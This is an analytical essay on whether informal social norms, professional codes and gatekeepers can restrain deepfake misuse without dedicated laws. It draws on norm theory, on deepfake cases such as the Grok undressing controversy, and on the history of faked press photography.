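# Can social norms contain the misuse of synthetic media without law?

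## What the question asks

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an AI system has generated, wholly or in part. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they did not do or say. According to Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), the word began in 2017 as the screen name of a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces on performers in pornographic films. He used deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on examples. Studios and skilled retouchers could fake a person's image long before that, but now people without those skills can do it with free software and pictures their target has put online.

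Writers define "deepfake" differently. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, counts any video produced using both a camera and a deep-learning system, and accepts the odd result that a camera with a learned autofocus makes deepfakes. Others keep the word for fakes whose makers mean to deceive, which excludes the well-known joke videos of Barack Obama and Tom Cruise. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, apply it to every highly realistic digital falsification. For a question about misuse, the best definition is based on the person depicted rather than on the software or the maker's intent. On this approach, a sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that someone has made with AI without that person's consent.

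### What can restrain people

A social norm is a rule people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to. In many circles, asking a friend before posting an unflattering photo of them is a social norm. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow such a rule only if they expect that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. Without those expectations, people lose the motive to comply, even if everyone still privately thinks the rule is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, behaviour matches normative belief only when people have both the conditional preference and the belief about others.

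Norms need backing when people are tempted to break them. The mildest backing is an informal sanction, a penalty that people impose without law, such as criticism, shunning, dismissal or loss of reputation. Friends who drop a teenager for sharing a faked nude of a classmate are imposing one. Informal sanctions can also work among strangers online. In 2014, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to call out Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black.

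A professional code is a set of written rules for an occupation that employers, associations or peers enforce. A news photographer who pastes an extra figure into a picture breaks such a code and may lose their job. The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, thinks readers still trust news photographs, even though anyone can alter a digital file, because manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished" among people who take pictures as evidence.

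Gatekeepers are parties that can refuse access to tools, audiences or payment, such as editors, platforms, app stores and card companies. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to remove the clothes from photographs of women. After a public backlash, the company limited the image tools to paying subscribers, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). Public disapproval helped get a gatekeeper to act, though only partially. The British government also threatened to ban X and Grok over the same images, as Harvard Gazette reported in *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026).

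Legal backing means a statute, court ruling or regulator that attaches a penalty or duty to conduct that a norm already condemns. The American example is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The first conviction came on April 9, 2026, after an Ohio man pleaded guilty, and the removal duty took effect in May 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

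Nearly everyone who misuses synthetic media is subject to older laws on fraud, harassment and copyright, so "without law" here means without laws aimed at deepfakes. The question is whether disapproval, codes and company rules would hold people back without such laws, and how much the laws add.

### Four misuses

Sexual deepfakes are the oldest misuse of synthetic media and, by most accounts, the most common. In a 2019 count that Kirkpatrick cites, 96 percent of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. These videos do harm even when viewers know they are fake, because the person shown has still become sexual material for strangers against her will. Few viewers believe, for example, that a famous actress really made the film. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern, and Carly Pace found in 2021 that roughly 90 percent of Americans wanted such images prohibited, as The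 Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm* reports. If public condemnation were enough to contain a misuse, this one would be the easiest to contain.

Fraud by impersonation is meant to deceive, and the person impersonated is usually not the one who loses money. The blog SmarterArticles, in *Your Face Is Not Yours* (2026), retells a CTV News report about Judy Skene, an 86-year-old in Ontario. She saw a Facebook advert in which a fake Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, promised that the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. Over the following months she cashed in a retirement fund, mortgaged her flat and lost about $900,000. The blog points out that Carney has a well-established claim over the use of his likeness, while Skene has a claim in fraud against people whom nobody can find. Their conduct was already a crime and nobody approves of it, but neither fact does much to stop a gang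 that is probably abroad and has no reputation to lose. The burden of stopping such fraud therefore falls on whoever carries the adverts and moves the money.

Political fakes raise a different difficulty because people disagree about what the rule should be. A doctored clip of a candidate may be a lie or a joke, and some jokes are later shared as real. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) examines the long-standing worry among philosophers and journalists that such clips will damage elections. American law is weakest here. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University treats deepfakes as essentially lies, which the First Amendment protects unless they involve some crime. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reported that Congress had acted on sexual images but still had no statute on political ones. Unlike most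 victims, politicians can call a press conference and produce the real recording.

Using a person's face or voice commercially, as in an advert they never agreed to make, is the misuse closest to an ordinary property dispute. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball after a television station broadcast his entire act without permission. The right has mostly served celebrities, and Kirkpatrick notes that it largely excludes non-commercial abuse because of its roots in commerce. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the Senate in June 2026, would create the first federal right over AI copies of a voice or likeness, with platform liability of up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

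Some would treat the four together. Feldman (2026), in *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime*, wants Congress to widen the Take It Down Act to any misappropriation of a person's likeness. A single rule would be easier to state and teach, but it would cover both conduct that nearly everyone condemns and conduct that many people defend, such as political satire.

### Two meanings of "contain"

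Someone who asks whether norms can contain deepfakes may be asking whether people will still be able to believe recordings, or whether a given person can expect not to be faked. The answers can differ. Suppose people in some country watch a million different clips in a year and a hundred of them are deepfakes (the numbers are invented). A viewer who believed every clip would be wrong only once in ten thousand times, a lower error rate than most sources of information have. But all hundred fakes might show the same schoolteacher, and norms would then have failed to protect her even though recordings were still trustworthy on average.

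Habgood-Coote's argument is about how reliable recordings are on average. He grants that deceptive deepfakes weaken video as evidence, but he sees this as a matter of degree, because people already cut footage misleadingly, slow it down or post it with a false caption. Viewers can still learn from video when people occasionally break the norms for making and sharing it. He expects the most serious harms to fall on minority and marginalised groups. A shorter version of the argument, Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), describes the communities that deepfakes target as "less protected by social norms around misinformation." The leading defender of norms therefore partly concedes that a norm can keep recordings reliable in general while failing particular people.

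Franks and Waldman (2019), in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, start from the people targeted. In their view, a fake that looks like a real recording of someone having sex is "unanswerable" because the victim cannot speak back to it as she could to an insult or a bad argument. If targets then leave public life online, they bear the loss first, whatever happens to people's trust in video generally.

How far each person's protection should reach is in dispute. Kirkpatrick takes up a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman, and neither she nor anyone else can ever see it or learn that it exists. Kirkpatrick thinks the man still wrongs her by taking over her authority to decide what her face is used to do, much as a forger wrongs you by signing your cheque, even for a sum you really owe. He admits that he is at a stalemate with readers who don't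 share this intuition. But if he is right, neither shaming nor prosecution can address some wrongs, because both depend on somebody finding out. Containment in the personal sense has to mean fewer fakes, less spread, and some recourse for the person shown, rather than that nobody is ever faked.

### Three positions

Habgood-Coote holds that trust in recordings depends mostly on norms. People who believe a photograph rely on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and that practice stays reliable because its members police it. He would like "deepfake" to become a term of reproach, as "fake" did among journalists around 1900.

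The American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks consider law indispensable. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), they argue that people who publish others' intimate pictures have little to fear from a civil suit, which most victims cannot afford and which cannot undo the publication, but more to fear from a criminal record, which usually lasts for life. Franks and Waldman extend the argument to deepfakes and add that leaving them unregulated is also a choice, which favours harassers.

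According to the expressive theory of law, law works largely by strengthening norms. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, describes how laws can shift norms by "making statements" about conduct, apart from controlling it directly. Robert Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, argues that a law can tip a system of norms into a new equilibrium. A law's expressive effect is the change it makes in what people think is wrong or common, apart from any fear of punishment. The usual example is smoking. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, say that anti-smoking laws helped change its image from sophisticated to undesirable.

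The camps overlap. Citron belongs to two of them, and she and Franks had already argued in their article that criminal law was necessary "to convey the proper level of social condemnation." Habgood-Coote mainly criticises the hope that detection software will solve the problem, and he doesn't argue against statutes. Advocates of law don't support every law, either. According to Lawfare, some of the groups that had campaigned for years against nonconsensual intimate images had serious reservations about the Take It Down Act as Congress passed it. The positions differ mostly over cause and effect. If norms are the main restraint, misuse should fall wherever a community organises against it, with or without a statute. If penalties are, misuse should fall once enforcement is credible. If Sunstein and Cooter are right, attitudes should change once a law passes, even where prosecutors rarely use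 it.

### What would count as evidence

No single method tests all of this. Surveys measure what people condemn, but a norm also needs people to believe that others condemn the misuse and comply, which Kugler's 90 percent doesn't measure. Experiments can isolate the effect of telling people that a law exists, but usually on their stated views rather than their behavior. Studies of deepfake forums and AI companies examine real conduct, but only where researchers can observe it, so they miss private use. Counts taken before and after a law come closest to answering the question, but a fall in traffic on one banned site may reflect displacement, in which misuse moves to another site, tool or country instead of stopping.

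The case for norms relies partly on history. American newspapers went from routinely doctoring photographs to treating the practice as disgraceful, and photographers and journalists drove much of that change themselves. This episode refutes the claims that nobody has ever faced a flood of convincing fakes and that only a technical fix or a statute could stem one. It can't show that the same thing will happen again, since that depends on whether the conditions match. A newspaper photographer had an employer, a byline and colleagues whose respect mattered, while someone with an undressing app may have none of these. Law also played some part in the longer history of faked photographs. William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, stood trial in 1869, almost three decades before journalists turned against faking.

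Habgood-Coote was also calm partly because deepfakes were still poor when he wrote. He pointed to a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which the head sat off-centre on the neck, and to the skill and large sets of images that a good fake then required. That part of his argument is weaker now, because by January 2026 a user of X needed only one photograph and a typed request to make a deepfake.

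## When informal norms hold without law

The best-known evidence that people can keep order without law comes from Shasta County, a rural part of northern California. *Order without Law* (Ellickson, 1991) describes how ranchers and their neighbours there dealt with the damage that escaped cattle did. Someone who makes a deepfake is in nearly the opposite position, since he can do it alone, at home, to a person he will never meet. Other scholars have built a field on Ellickson's findings, and much of their work concerns what a community has to be like before its norms can stand in for law.

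### Ranchers who stayed out of court

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher and a farmer who bargain over crops damaged by the rancher's stray cattle, and who both know which of them would win in court. Ellickson, who had this famous story in mind, found that real neighbours paid little attention to who would win.

Shasta County offered a rough natural comparison because the law on stray cattle differed from one area to another. On "open range" a cattle owner generally owed nothing for damage to unfenced land, and on "closed range" he had to pay. According to McAdams (1997), in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, this legal difference had no effect on how neighbours resolved certain disputes. According to *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of the book, good neighbours almost never sued, even when severely provoked. They gossiped about a careless owner,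 and if that failed, some retaliated against his animals. Residents still fought politically over whether to convert areas from open to closed range, though hardly anyone acted on the change afterwards.

They stayed out of court partly because of the cost. The economist Bryan Caplan stresses in his review of the book that most people find common-sense norms easier because learning the law and going through formal procedures is so expensive. The same applies to someone who can't afford a lawyer after her ex-boyfriend posts a faked nude of her, but she can fall back on norms only if the people around him enforce them.

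Ellickson hypothesised from the ranchers' behaviour that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise the total welfare they get from their everyday dealings. A close-knit group, roughly, is one where no member has much more power than the rest and news of who has behaved badly spreads easily. He found similar patterns among nineteenth-century whalers and professors who photocopied each other's articles in breach of copyright.

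Ellickson's hypothesis is about how members of a group deal "with one another" and does not cover their treatment of outsiders. Professors who swap photocopies all gain from the practice, while publishers bear any lost sales. Eric Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, includes this limit when he states the hypothesis, restricting it to closely knit, well-informed and similarly endowed people whose cooperation does not harm others. If ten friends trade sexual deepfakes of women they know, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect them to consider the women, however considerate they are to each other.

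Shasta County also had more law than it may seem, since the ranchers had the right to sue and chose not to use it. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review in the *Yale Law Journal*, points to places where Ellickson himself suggests that law affects informal order. So his study is evidence that people can settle disputes without using the law where property law already establishes who owns the land and the cows. Deepfakes are in a somewhat similar position because older laws already cover them in part, but a rancher's claim to his field was much clearer than most people's claim to control pictures of their own face.

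### What has to be in people's heads

Ellickson's hypothesis concerns which groups produce norms. Bicchieri's work concerns what a norm is, and she gives her conditional account an exact form in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book. She takes a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
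2. They prefer to follow R in S, provided that they believe enough others follow it, and that they believe enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people need a further belief, that those others want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

The norm is also *followed* if enough of these people think the conditions are met. A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone follows it, because everyone is waiting for others to do so first.

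Bicchieri illustrates her second condition with a game. To apply her payoffs to synthetic media, suppose two classmates each have photographs of the other and are tempted to make a humiliating fake. If both refrain, each gets 3. If only one makes a fake, the faker gets 4 and the target gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. Faking earns a point more whatever the other does, so two selfish classmates will both fake and get 1 each. Someone who follows norms ranks the outcomes differently. She most wants both to refrain, but if the other is going to fake her, she would rather retaliate than be the only one who refrains. Two such classmates each want to match what the other does, much as drivers want to keep to the same side of the road. Both refraining and both faking are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

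In the game, each player can hurt the other, which is often untrue of synthetic media. A man who has no pictures online and makes fakes of a woman he follows would have to stop under a general rule against faking, and he would gain little from it, since nobody was going to make fakes of him.

Bicchieri also expects some cheating under any norm that conflicts with self-interest, and is particularly interested in norms about private behaviour. Her example is premarital sex. People can't observe it, so they judge how common it is from visible consequences such as teenage pregnancy. If couples take precautions, public support for the norm against it can continue alongside widespread private deviance. She conjectures that such norms last longer because nobody sees the breaches, and may then collapse quickly once people learn how many there are. A sexual deepfake that never leaves its maker's phone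 is even better hidden than the breaches she describes.

People also get around norms by disputing whether they apply. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers in a study that Bicchieri cites, repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and later claim a favour back. They still accepted that favours should be returned, but made sure never to receive one. Someone who calls a fake "parody" or "fan art" does something similar, and can do so while sincerely agreeing that deepfakes are wrong.

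### Esteem, and what it needs

Punishing people takes effort and can be dangerous. McAdams explains why bystanders do it anyway: people want the good opinion of others, and bystanders can withhold it without effort or risk, since they can think less of a colleague without confronting him. The penalty is usually tiny, but McAdams argues that it can grow. Once most people comply, those who don't stand out more and so have more reason to comply, and some people start competing to be exemplary.

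McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in their survey *Norms in Law and Economics*, give three conditions under which a desire for esteem produces a norm. There has to be a strong pattern of approval or disapproval, some risk that others will detect the conduct, and something close to common knowledge of both. Common knowledge of disapproval requires each person to know that the others disapprove, and to know that they know it. For example, every boy in a sixth-form common room might privately think that faked nudes of classmates are vile, but laugh along because he thinks the others find them funny. There would then be no norm against the images, even though all the boys disapprove of them.

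The second condition is the hardest to meet for deepfakes. As McAdams and Rasmusen put it, disapproval can "be avoided by misbehaving secretly." They contrast disapproval with guilt, which a person feels even if nobody else finds out. They also describe an intermediate feeling, shame at falling short of other people's standards, which people can also feel in private. So a man alone with an undressing app still faces guilt and perhaps shame, which may be enough to stop most men. But guilt is hard to create on demand, because people's moral beliefs are difficult to change after childhood. McAdams and Rasmusen also predict that more people will break a norm if the benefit of breaking it rises while the guilt stays the same.

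### Strangers online

In the 1990s some legal scholars, the best known being David Johnson and David Post, hoped that the internet could largely govern itself. Johnson and Post thought territorial governments were badly placed to make rules for it, and imagined online communities with their own rules and virtual courts, modeled on medieval merchants' courts. *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms* (Lemley 1998) is a reply to them, and most of its objections also apply to deepfakes.

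Mark Lemley points out that almost all the evidence for norms comes from small groups with a stable membership, such as ranchers or diamond merchants. Members have time to learn the rules and care what the others think of them. "It is hard to punish a loner or a transient effectively," he writes. By the time he wrote, the internet had grown from under a million scientists to more than a hundred million people, and each wave of newcomers had swept away the old customs. The early users' rule against commercial messages, for example, was all but gone. People feel anonymous in a crowd that size, and they may do things in front of strangers that they would be ashamed to do in front of friends.

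Lemley's best example is robots.txt, a file that a website's owner can use to ask the automated programs that crawl and catalogue web pages to stay away from some or all of the site. Nothing in the technology forces a crawler to obey, and Lemley thought the law probably didn't either. Well-meaning operators followed the norm anyway, but the operators whom owners most wanted to keep out had no reason to. A pledge by reputable AI companies not to produce sexual deepfakes could easily fail in the same way if people can get the images from a company that never signed it.

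Lemley thinks smaller online communities can do better, up to a point. He mentions the WELL, an early discussion forum that many writers compared to a small town. A group of a hundred people on a mailing list can teach newcomers its rules and scold those who break them. But members can easily leave, outsiders can ignore the rules, and the rules themselves may be bad. He gives white supremacists as an example of a group whose norms nobody should defer to.

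Lemley calls his essay a polemic, and he doesn't weigh the faults of public law against the faults of norms. He mainly attacks the idea that courts should defer to internet customs, which is a separate question from whether customs restrain anyone. He also wrote before most people had accounts in their own names and bosses who could search for them. Levin, in *Building Social Norms on the Internet*, written a few years later, agrees that anonymity and dispersion change how norms form online but argues that software design can help to build them. Levin describes engineers' attempts to do this in online auctions and digital music, which had mixed results. Public ratings on an auction site, for example, can give a seller who will never meet his buyers a reputation to protect.

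### Six conditions

We can use these arguments to list the circumstances in which norms should restrain misuse with little help from law.

1. Other people can identify the offender. Esteem and reputation attach to a person, or at least to an account the person wants to keep.
2. The offender deals with the same people repeatedly, so that their opinion tomorrow matters to him today.
3. Breaches are visible. Someone has to notice that a picture is fake, or that a fake exists at all.
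4. The victims belong to the group whose members enforce the norm. Otherwise the group may look after its own members at other people's expense.
5. Members share a judgement about what is wrong, and know that they share it.
6. Someone can exclude offenders from something they want, such as a job, an audience or a tool.

Strength on some of the listed conditions can make up for weakness on others. McAdams and Rasmusen describe a norm in Chicago that whoever digs a parking space out of the snow gets to keep it. Drivers there may be strangers, but the norm can still be enforced because a driver who takes the space has to leave his car in it. McAdams and Rasmusen imagine a broken window as the penalty. The city's mayor more or less endorsed the custom, warning people not to park in a spot that somebody else had spent a long time clearing.

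The sixth condition is the only one that doesn't require a community. An app store can remove an undressing app even if its makers feel no shame and its customers are anonymous. This is still restraint without law, but it depends on the gatekeeper's own motives, which may have more to do with advertisers than with conscience.

### The arithmetic of getting caught

The first and third conditions matter so much because penalties work only on people who expect a real chance of facing them. Here is a deliberately crude example, with invented numbers. A man would get a benefit of 20 from posting a sexual deepfake of a colleague. If people trace it to him, he loses friends and perhaps his job, which costs him 100. He is deterred when

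chance of being identified × penalty > gain.

At a 50 percent chance the expected penalty is 50, which is above 20, so he refrains. At a 1 percent chance it is 1, and he goes ahead. With these figures, disapproval stops him only if the chance exceeds 20 percent.

Now suppose a legislature makes the act a crime and the total penalty rises tenfold, to 1,000. At a 1 percent chance of being identified, the expected penalty is 10, which is still too low to deter him. At 5 percent it is 50, and he refrains. Without the new law, a 5 percent chance would have meant an expected penalty of only 5. In this example, neither the harsher penalty nor the better identification is enough alone, but together they deter him. A statute that nobody can enforce against anonymous posters may do little to make them fear punishment, whatever its effect on people's sense of right and wrong.

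Cheap tools matter partly because they change this calculation. Suppose that making the fake by hand once took an evening of skilled work, which the man counted as a loss of 15. His net gain was then only 5, and any chance of being identified above 5 percent was enough to deter him. Free software that does the work for him raises that threshold to 20 percent, so misuse can spread even if nobody's morals change.

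Many people follow norms without calculating whether breaking them is worthwhile. Bicchieri objects to theories that people obey norms only because they fear sanctions or have fully internalised the rule, since experiments have found people complying when neither seems to be true. Often they recognise a kind of situation and do what is customary in it. For some, believing that others legitimately expect them to comply is enough. The calculation matters for everyone else, and on the internet that can be a large number of people.

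Suppose a site has a million users and 99 percent of them would never make a deepfake of anyone. That leaves 10,000 offenders, even though the norm is very successful by most standards and would count as one the population follows on Bicchieri's definition. At 99.9 percent compliance there are still 1,000. In a village of a hundred people, 99 percent compliance leaves one offender. Everybody knows where he lives, and his cattle can trample only the fields nearby. Each offender on the site can make deepfakes of any number of people, anywhere.

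Visibility makes this worse, because a user who scrolls through the site sees the 10,000 fakes but not the 990,000 people who refrain. The user may conclude that everyone makes them. On Bicchieri's account, that mistake could weaken the norm among people who would otherwise have followed it. Campaigners who publicise how common deepfakes have become run the same risk, though they may need the publicity to get anyone to act.

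### Where the theorists disagree

The theorists agree on a good deal, but they differ about why people comply. Feldman and MacCoun (2003) compare four explanations: Ellickson's stress on reciprocity and reputation, McAdams's on approval, Eric Posner's on signalling, and the law professor Robert Cooter's on internalised values. The differences hardly matter for ranchers, since all four accounts predict that a rancher will pay for his neighbour's fence, but they matter a lot for an anonymous man with an image generator. If Cooter is right, the man may well hold back, because his conscience still restrains him when he is anonymous. Concern for his reputation gives him no reason to hold back, and concern for approval does so only if he thinks someone might find out.

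Posner's account is the least comforting of the four. He thinks people follow many norms to signal that they would make good long-term partners. If the audience for that signal is a group chat, then a teenager could share a faked nude for much the same reason that another refuses to, because each wants to show his own friends that he is one of them. McAdams and Rasmusen would not call this a norm. They reserve the word for regular behaviour that people support by thinking it right, and use "convention" for behaviour that rests on self-interest alone. They are also somewhat suspicious of signalling models, which can "explain" practically anything given the right assumptions.

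The definition also affects what counts as evidence. Ellickson thought the best evidence that a rule is operating is that people routinely punish those they catch breaking it. McAdams and Rasmusen mostly agree, but point out that people can in theory punish out of convention, without moral feeling. A company that sacks an employee over a deepfake may be enforcing a norm or avoiding bad press. If it is avoiding bad press, the sackings will presumably stop when the press loses interest.

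They also disagree about whether norms are beneficial. Ellickson is fairly optimistic about close-knit groups. McAdams argues that the desire for esteem can also sustain norms that leave people worse off, and he and Rasmusen give racial discrimination as a case where norms can sustain a bad practice until law ends it. McAdams also notes that legal protection of privacy impedes norms, since people can't disapprove of conduct they can't see. Online anonymity therefore involves a trade-off, because it protects people who make deepfakes as well as people, including some victims, who need to speak without being found.

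Lemley sees an advantage in law's ability to bind people who never agreed to it or never heard of it, whereas a norm gets its legitimacy from the group that endorses it. Even Richard Epstein, who favors custom and whom Lemley quotes, thinks customs can arise without law but may need legal force "to maintain them against systematic defection."

### What to expect of deepfakes

The six conditions lead to quite different answers for different misuses. The table shows a guess for some typical cases, with the Shasta rancher for comparison.

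| Case | Offender identifiable | Repeated dealings | Breach visible | Victim in the group | Shared judgement | Someone can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancher whose cattle stray | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neighbours can shun him |
| Advertiser who uses an actor's face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the trade | Mostly | Agencies, clients, broadcasters |
| Pupil who fakes a classmate | Often | Yes | Once it circulates | Yes | Unclear among pupils | School |
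| Campaign that fakes a rival | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Splits by party | Broadcasters and platforms, if willing |
| Anonymous user who fakes a stranger | Rarely | Only under a screen name | Often only to other users | No | Not on his site | Hosts, app stores, card companies |
| Gang that clones a voice for fraud | Rarely | No | After the money has gone | No | Yes, but the gang doesn't care | Banks, phone companies, platforms |

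If these guesses are right, norms should work best where the person making the fake is identifiable and has a client and a career, which covers much commercial use. They should work tolerably well in schools, as long as pupils know that their classmates disapprove and an adult acts when the picture surfaces. Political fakes are an odd case because the offender is often known and his own supporters may cheer him on. Disapproval from the other party does him little harm and might even help him.

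Norms are likely to be least effective against anonymous sexual deepfakes and fraud. Nearly everybody condemns both, but condemnation is only one of six conditions, and a man who posts under a screen name to an audience that shares his tastes feels little of it. His site may well have its own norms, perhaps strict ones, about how members treat each other. Ellickson's hypothesis predicts such norms, and also predicts that they would not protect the woman in the picture.

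In those two cases, enforcement falls mostly to gatekeepers, because they don't need to identify or shame the offender. But if nine hosts refuse an undressing app and a tenth accepts it, the app moves to the tenth, a weakness Lemley also saw in robots.txt. Refusals should therefore work best where there are few alternatives, as with card payments or the two big app stores, and worst where anyone can download a model and run it at home.

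## How press photography came to forbid faking

Among people who have worked with pictures for a living, newspaper photographers most resemble Ellickson's ranchers, and their turn against faking is the best example for defenders of norms. The main history of that change, Tucher's *I believe in faking* (2017), does not attribute it to any statute.

### From trade term to insult

Until the 1880s printers had no practical way to print photographs in newspapers, so engravers copied them by hand and often improved them. The halftone process, which turns a photograph into printable dots, made copying unnecessary, but people kept altering the pictures. In 1884 the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that all photographs were altered "to a greater or lesser degree" before they reached the newspaper, because few had enough "spirit" as they were. Habgood-Coote quotes the remark as evidence that the practice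 was common.

In journalism, "fake" was first a reporters' word. Tucher traces it from theatre and underworld slang into the journalists' manuals of the mid-1880s, where it meant adding harmless colour to a story. If a society wedding began less than an hour before the deadline, the reporter made up the parts he couldn't have seen. One trade writer thought a story about a professor's indiscretion read better if the "washed-out blonde" of 23 who had tempted him became a brunette of 16. An 1894 handbook advised reporters to be truthful about the essentials and use their imagination for the rest. Many out-of-town contributors also had a financial reason to fake, since newspapers paid them by the column inch.

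Faking always had more critics than defenders, and by the late 1890s the critics had won. Papers that sold themselves on facts were growing, and their reporters had begun to see themselves as professionals and to find it embarrassing to boast about making things up. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational *New York World* put up newsroom signs reading "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!" Some reporters still made things up but now denied it, as one would expect when a norm exists and some people still find it worth breaking. By then the public was using "fake" to describe butter, prizefights and wills.

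Photographers adopted the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". Habgood-Coote uses this line in his account of newspaper pictures, but the editor was talking about photographers in general, including those who removed sitters' wrinkles for a living. In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America "I believe in faking" and reportedly delighted the audience. In *Ye Fakers* (1903), the photographer Edward Steichen mocked critics who thought a manipulated print irrational, though he allowed that it "may not be a photograph."

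News photographers, a new occupation around 1900, instead publicly opposed faking. They competed with sketch artists, who could draw an event without attending it. Editors at the *New York Herald* usually no longer sent an artist out with the reporter. A photographer had to be at the event, and the trade press promoted this with stories of men crawling into drains and carrying their cameras up a cable of the Brooklyn Bridge. It also prominently exposed fakes. One newspaper had printed a picture of the wrong city on fire. Another had erased a crowd of onlookers from around the King of England as he inspected a machine gun, and a third had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds for a picture illustrating a suicide. The trade press said almost nothing about the small improvements to snow and sky that, according to Tucher, nearly everyone made and most people excused.

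The rule against faking began as a way for news photographers to distinguish themselves from others. Refusing to fake was part of what made their work worth buying, and colleagues who enforced the rule were protecting their own reputations as well as the public. The rule also took hold as honest pictures were becoming easier to take. Smaller cameras and faster shutters let a photographer capture a moving crowd instead of painting one in, and amateurs with their own cameras were learning what an untouched snapshot looked like. Image generators have the opposite effect, because they make faking easy while an honest picture still requires someone to go to the scene.

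### The tabloid that broke the rule

The *New York Evening Graphic*, which the publisher Bernarr Macfadden started in 1924, printed faked photographs on its front page. Its art department pasted the heads of real people onto photographs of models posed in a studio, and the editors called these pictures "composographs." Gurney Journey's *Composographs* (2013) describes how the paper built a courtroom scene from more than twenty photographs when a judge kept cameras out of a sensational divorce trial. The paper also printed composographs of the film star Rudolph Valentino's last operation and, later, of his arrival in heaven.

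The fakes sold papers. According to American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around* (1982), the heaven picture brought in a hundred thousand extra readers, and circulation eventually reached 350,000. But advertisers were wary, and the *Graphic* went bankrupt in 1932, after giving up composites in a late attempt to become respectable. The bankruptcy alone doesn't show that the market punished the paper for faking.

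Stepno's *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality* gives a reason to doubt that version. After months of reading the *Graphic* on microfilm, along with the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* and contemporary criticism, he concluded that nudity and bedroom scenes on the front page caused more uproar than faking did. Advertisers may have disliked the same things. The *Graphic*'s photo editor insisted that the composites were never meant to deceive, and few readers can have taken the picture of Valentino in the afterlife for a real photograph. Rival tabloids held the paper up as a bad example, but Stepno hints that they occasionally borrowed its methods. He also suggests that the public's habit of taking photographs as truth may have taken hold only in the 1930s, with *Life*, *Look* and the war photographers who came after.

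The *Graphic* therefore shows the norm's limits more than its strength. Respectable editors could shame its publisher only once he wanted to be respectable, which took eight years. Composites also continued to appear after the paper closed, most famously in the 1950 campaign against Senator Millard Tydings.

### How editors enforce the rule now

Associations and agencies have since put the rule in writing. The code of the US National Press Photographers Association forbids manipulating images in ways that can mislead viewers or misrepresent the people shown. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists not to use generative AI to add anything to a photograph or take anything out.

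Editors have enforced such rules against established photographers. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed Brian Walski, who had merged two photographs, taken moments apart, of a British soldier and a crowd of Iraqi civilians to make a stronger picture. In 2006 Reuters dropped Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer in Lebanon who had copied parts of the smoke in a picture of Beirut to make it look thicker, and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from its database. Allan Detrich resigned from the *Toledo Blade* in 2007 after he removed a pair of legs from a picture of a college baseball team, and the paper then found dozens more altered images.

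All three photographers got their pictures past their own editors. An employee of another newspaper noticed that some of Walski's civilians appeared twice, bloggers spotted the repeating smoke, and rival photographers' pictures of the baseball game showed the missing legs. Generated images are harder to catch in these ways, because they needn't contain copied patches and may show an event that never happened, which leaves no other photographs to compare.

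Photographers do get dismissed for faking, but dismissals don't measure how many take the risk. World Press Photo, the Dutch foundation that runs the best-known photojournalism contest, offers a rough measure. In the 2015 contest the organisers disqualified up to 20 percent of the entries that reached the penultimate round, according to Time. That is a lot for professionals who knew they would have to hand over the camera's original files at that stage and could expect to be caught cheating. The foundation's managing director spoke of carelessness. The foundation then published a detailed code on manipulation, but the rate the following year was still 16 percent, a figure that Tucher takes from the photography blog PetaPixel. The rate in daily news is probably lower, because photographers polish a contest entry more than a picture for tomorrow's paper.

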